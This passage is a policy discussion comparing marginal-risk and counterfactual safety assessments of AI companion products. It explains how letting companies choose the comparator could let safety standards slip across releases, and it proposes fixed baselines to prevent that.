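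A marginal-risk assessment follows the same logic as a counterfactual assessment of a companion, but it is easier to apply. Researchers know what to compare against, because nearly everyone has the internet, and they know that helping someone make a weapon is bad. With companions, they have to find out what each user would otherwise do and whether that would be better or worse. A marginal-risk assessment can also leave out benefits, whereas a companion's effect on lonely people is much of the reason for selling it.

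Judging products by marginal risk can let safety standards slip, and companion assessments would share this weakness if companies could choose the comparator. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, on conditions including that the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Without such conditions, each company could point to the last one's product and lower its standards a little further. If a regulator accepted any companion no more than 0.1 points worse than the one before, five releases could leave each user half a point worse off without any of them failing. An assessor can prevent this by comparing every release with the same two things: what users would do with no companion, and the safest version that any company has shown it can build.
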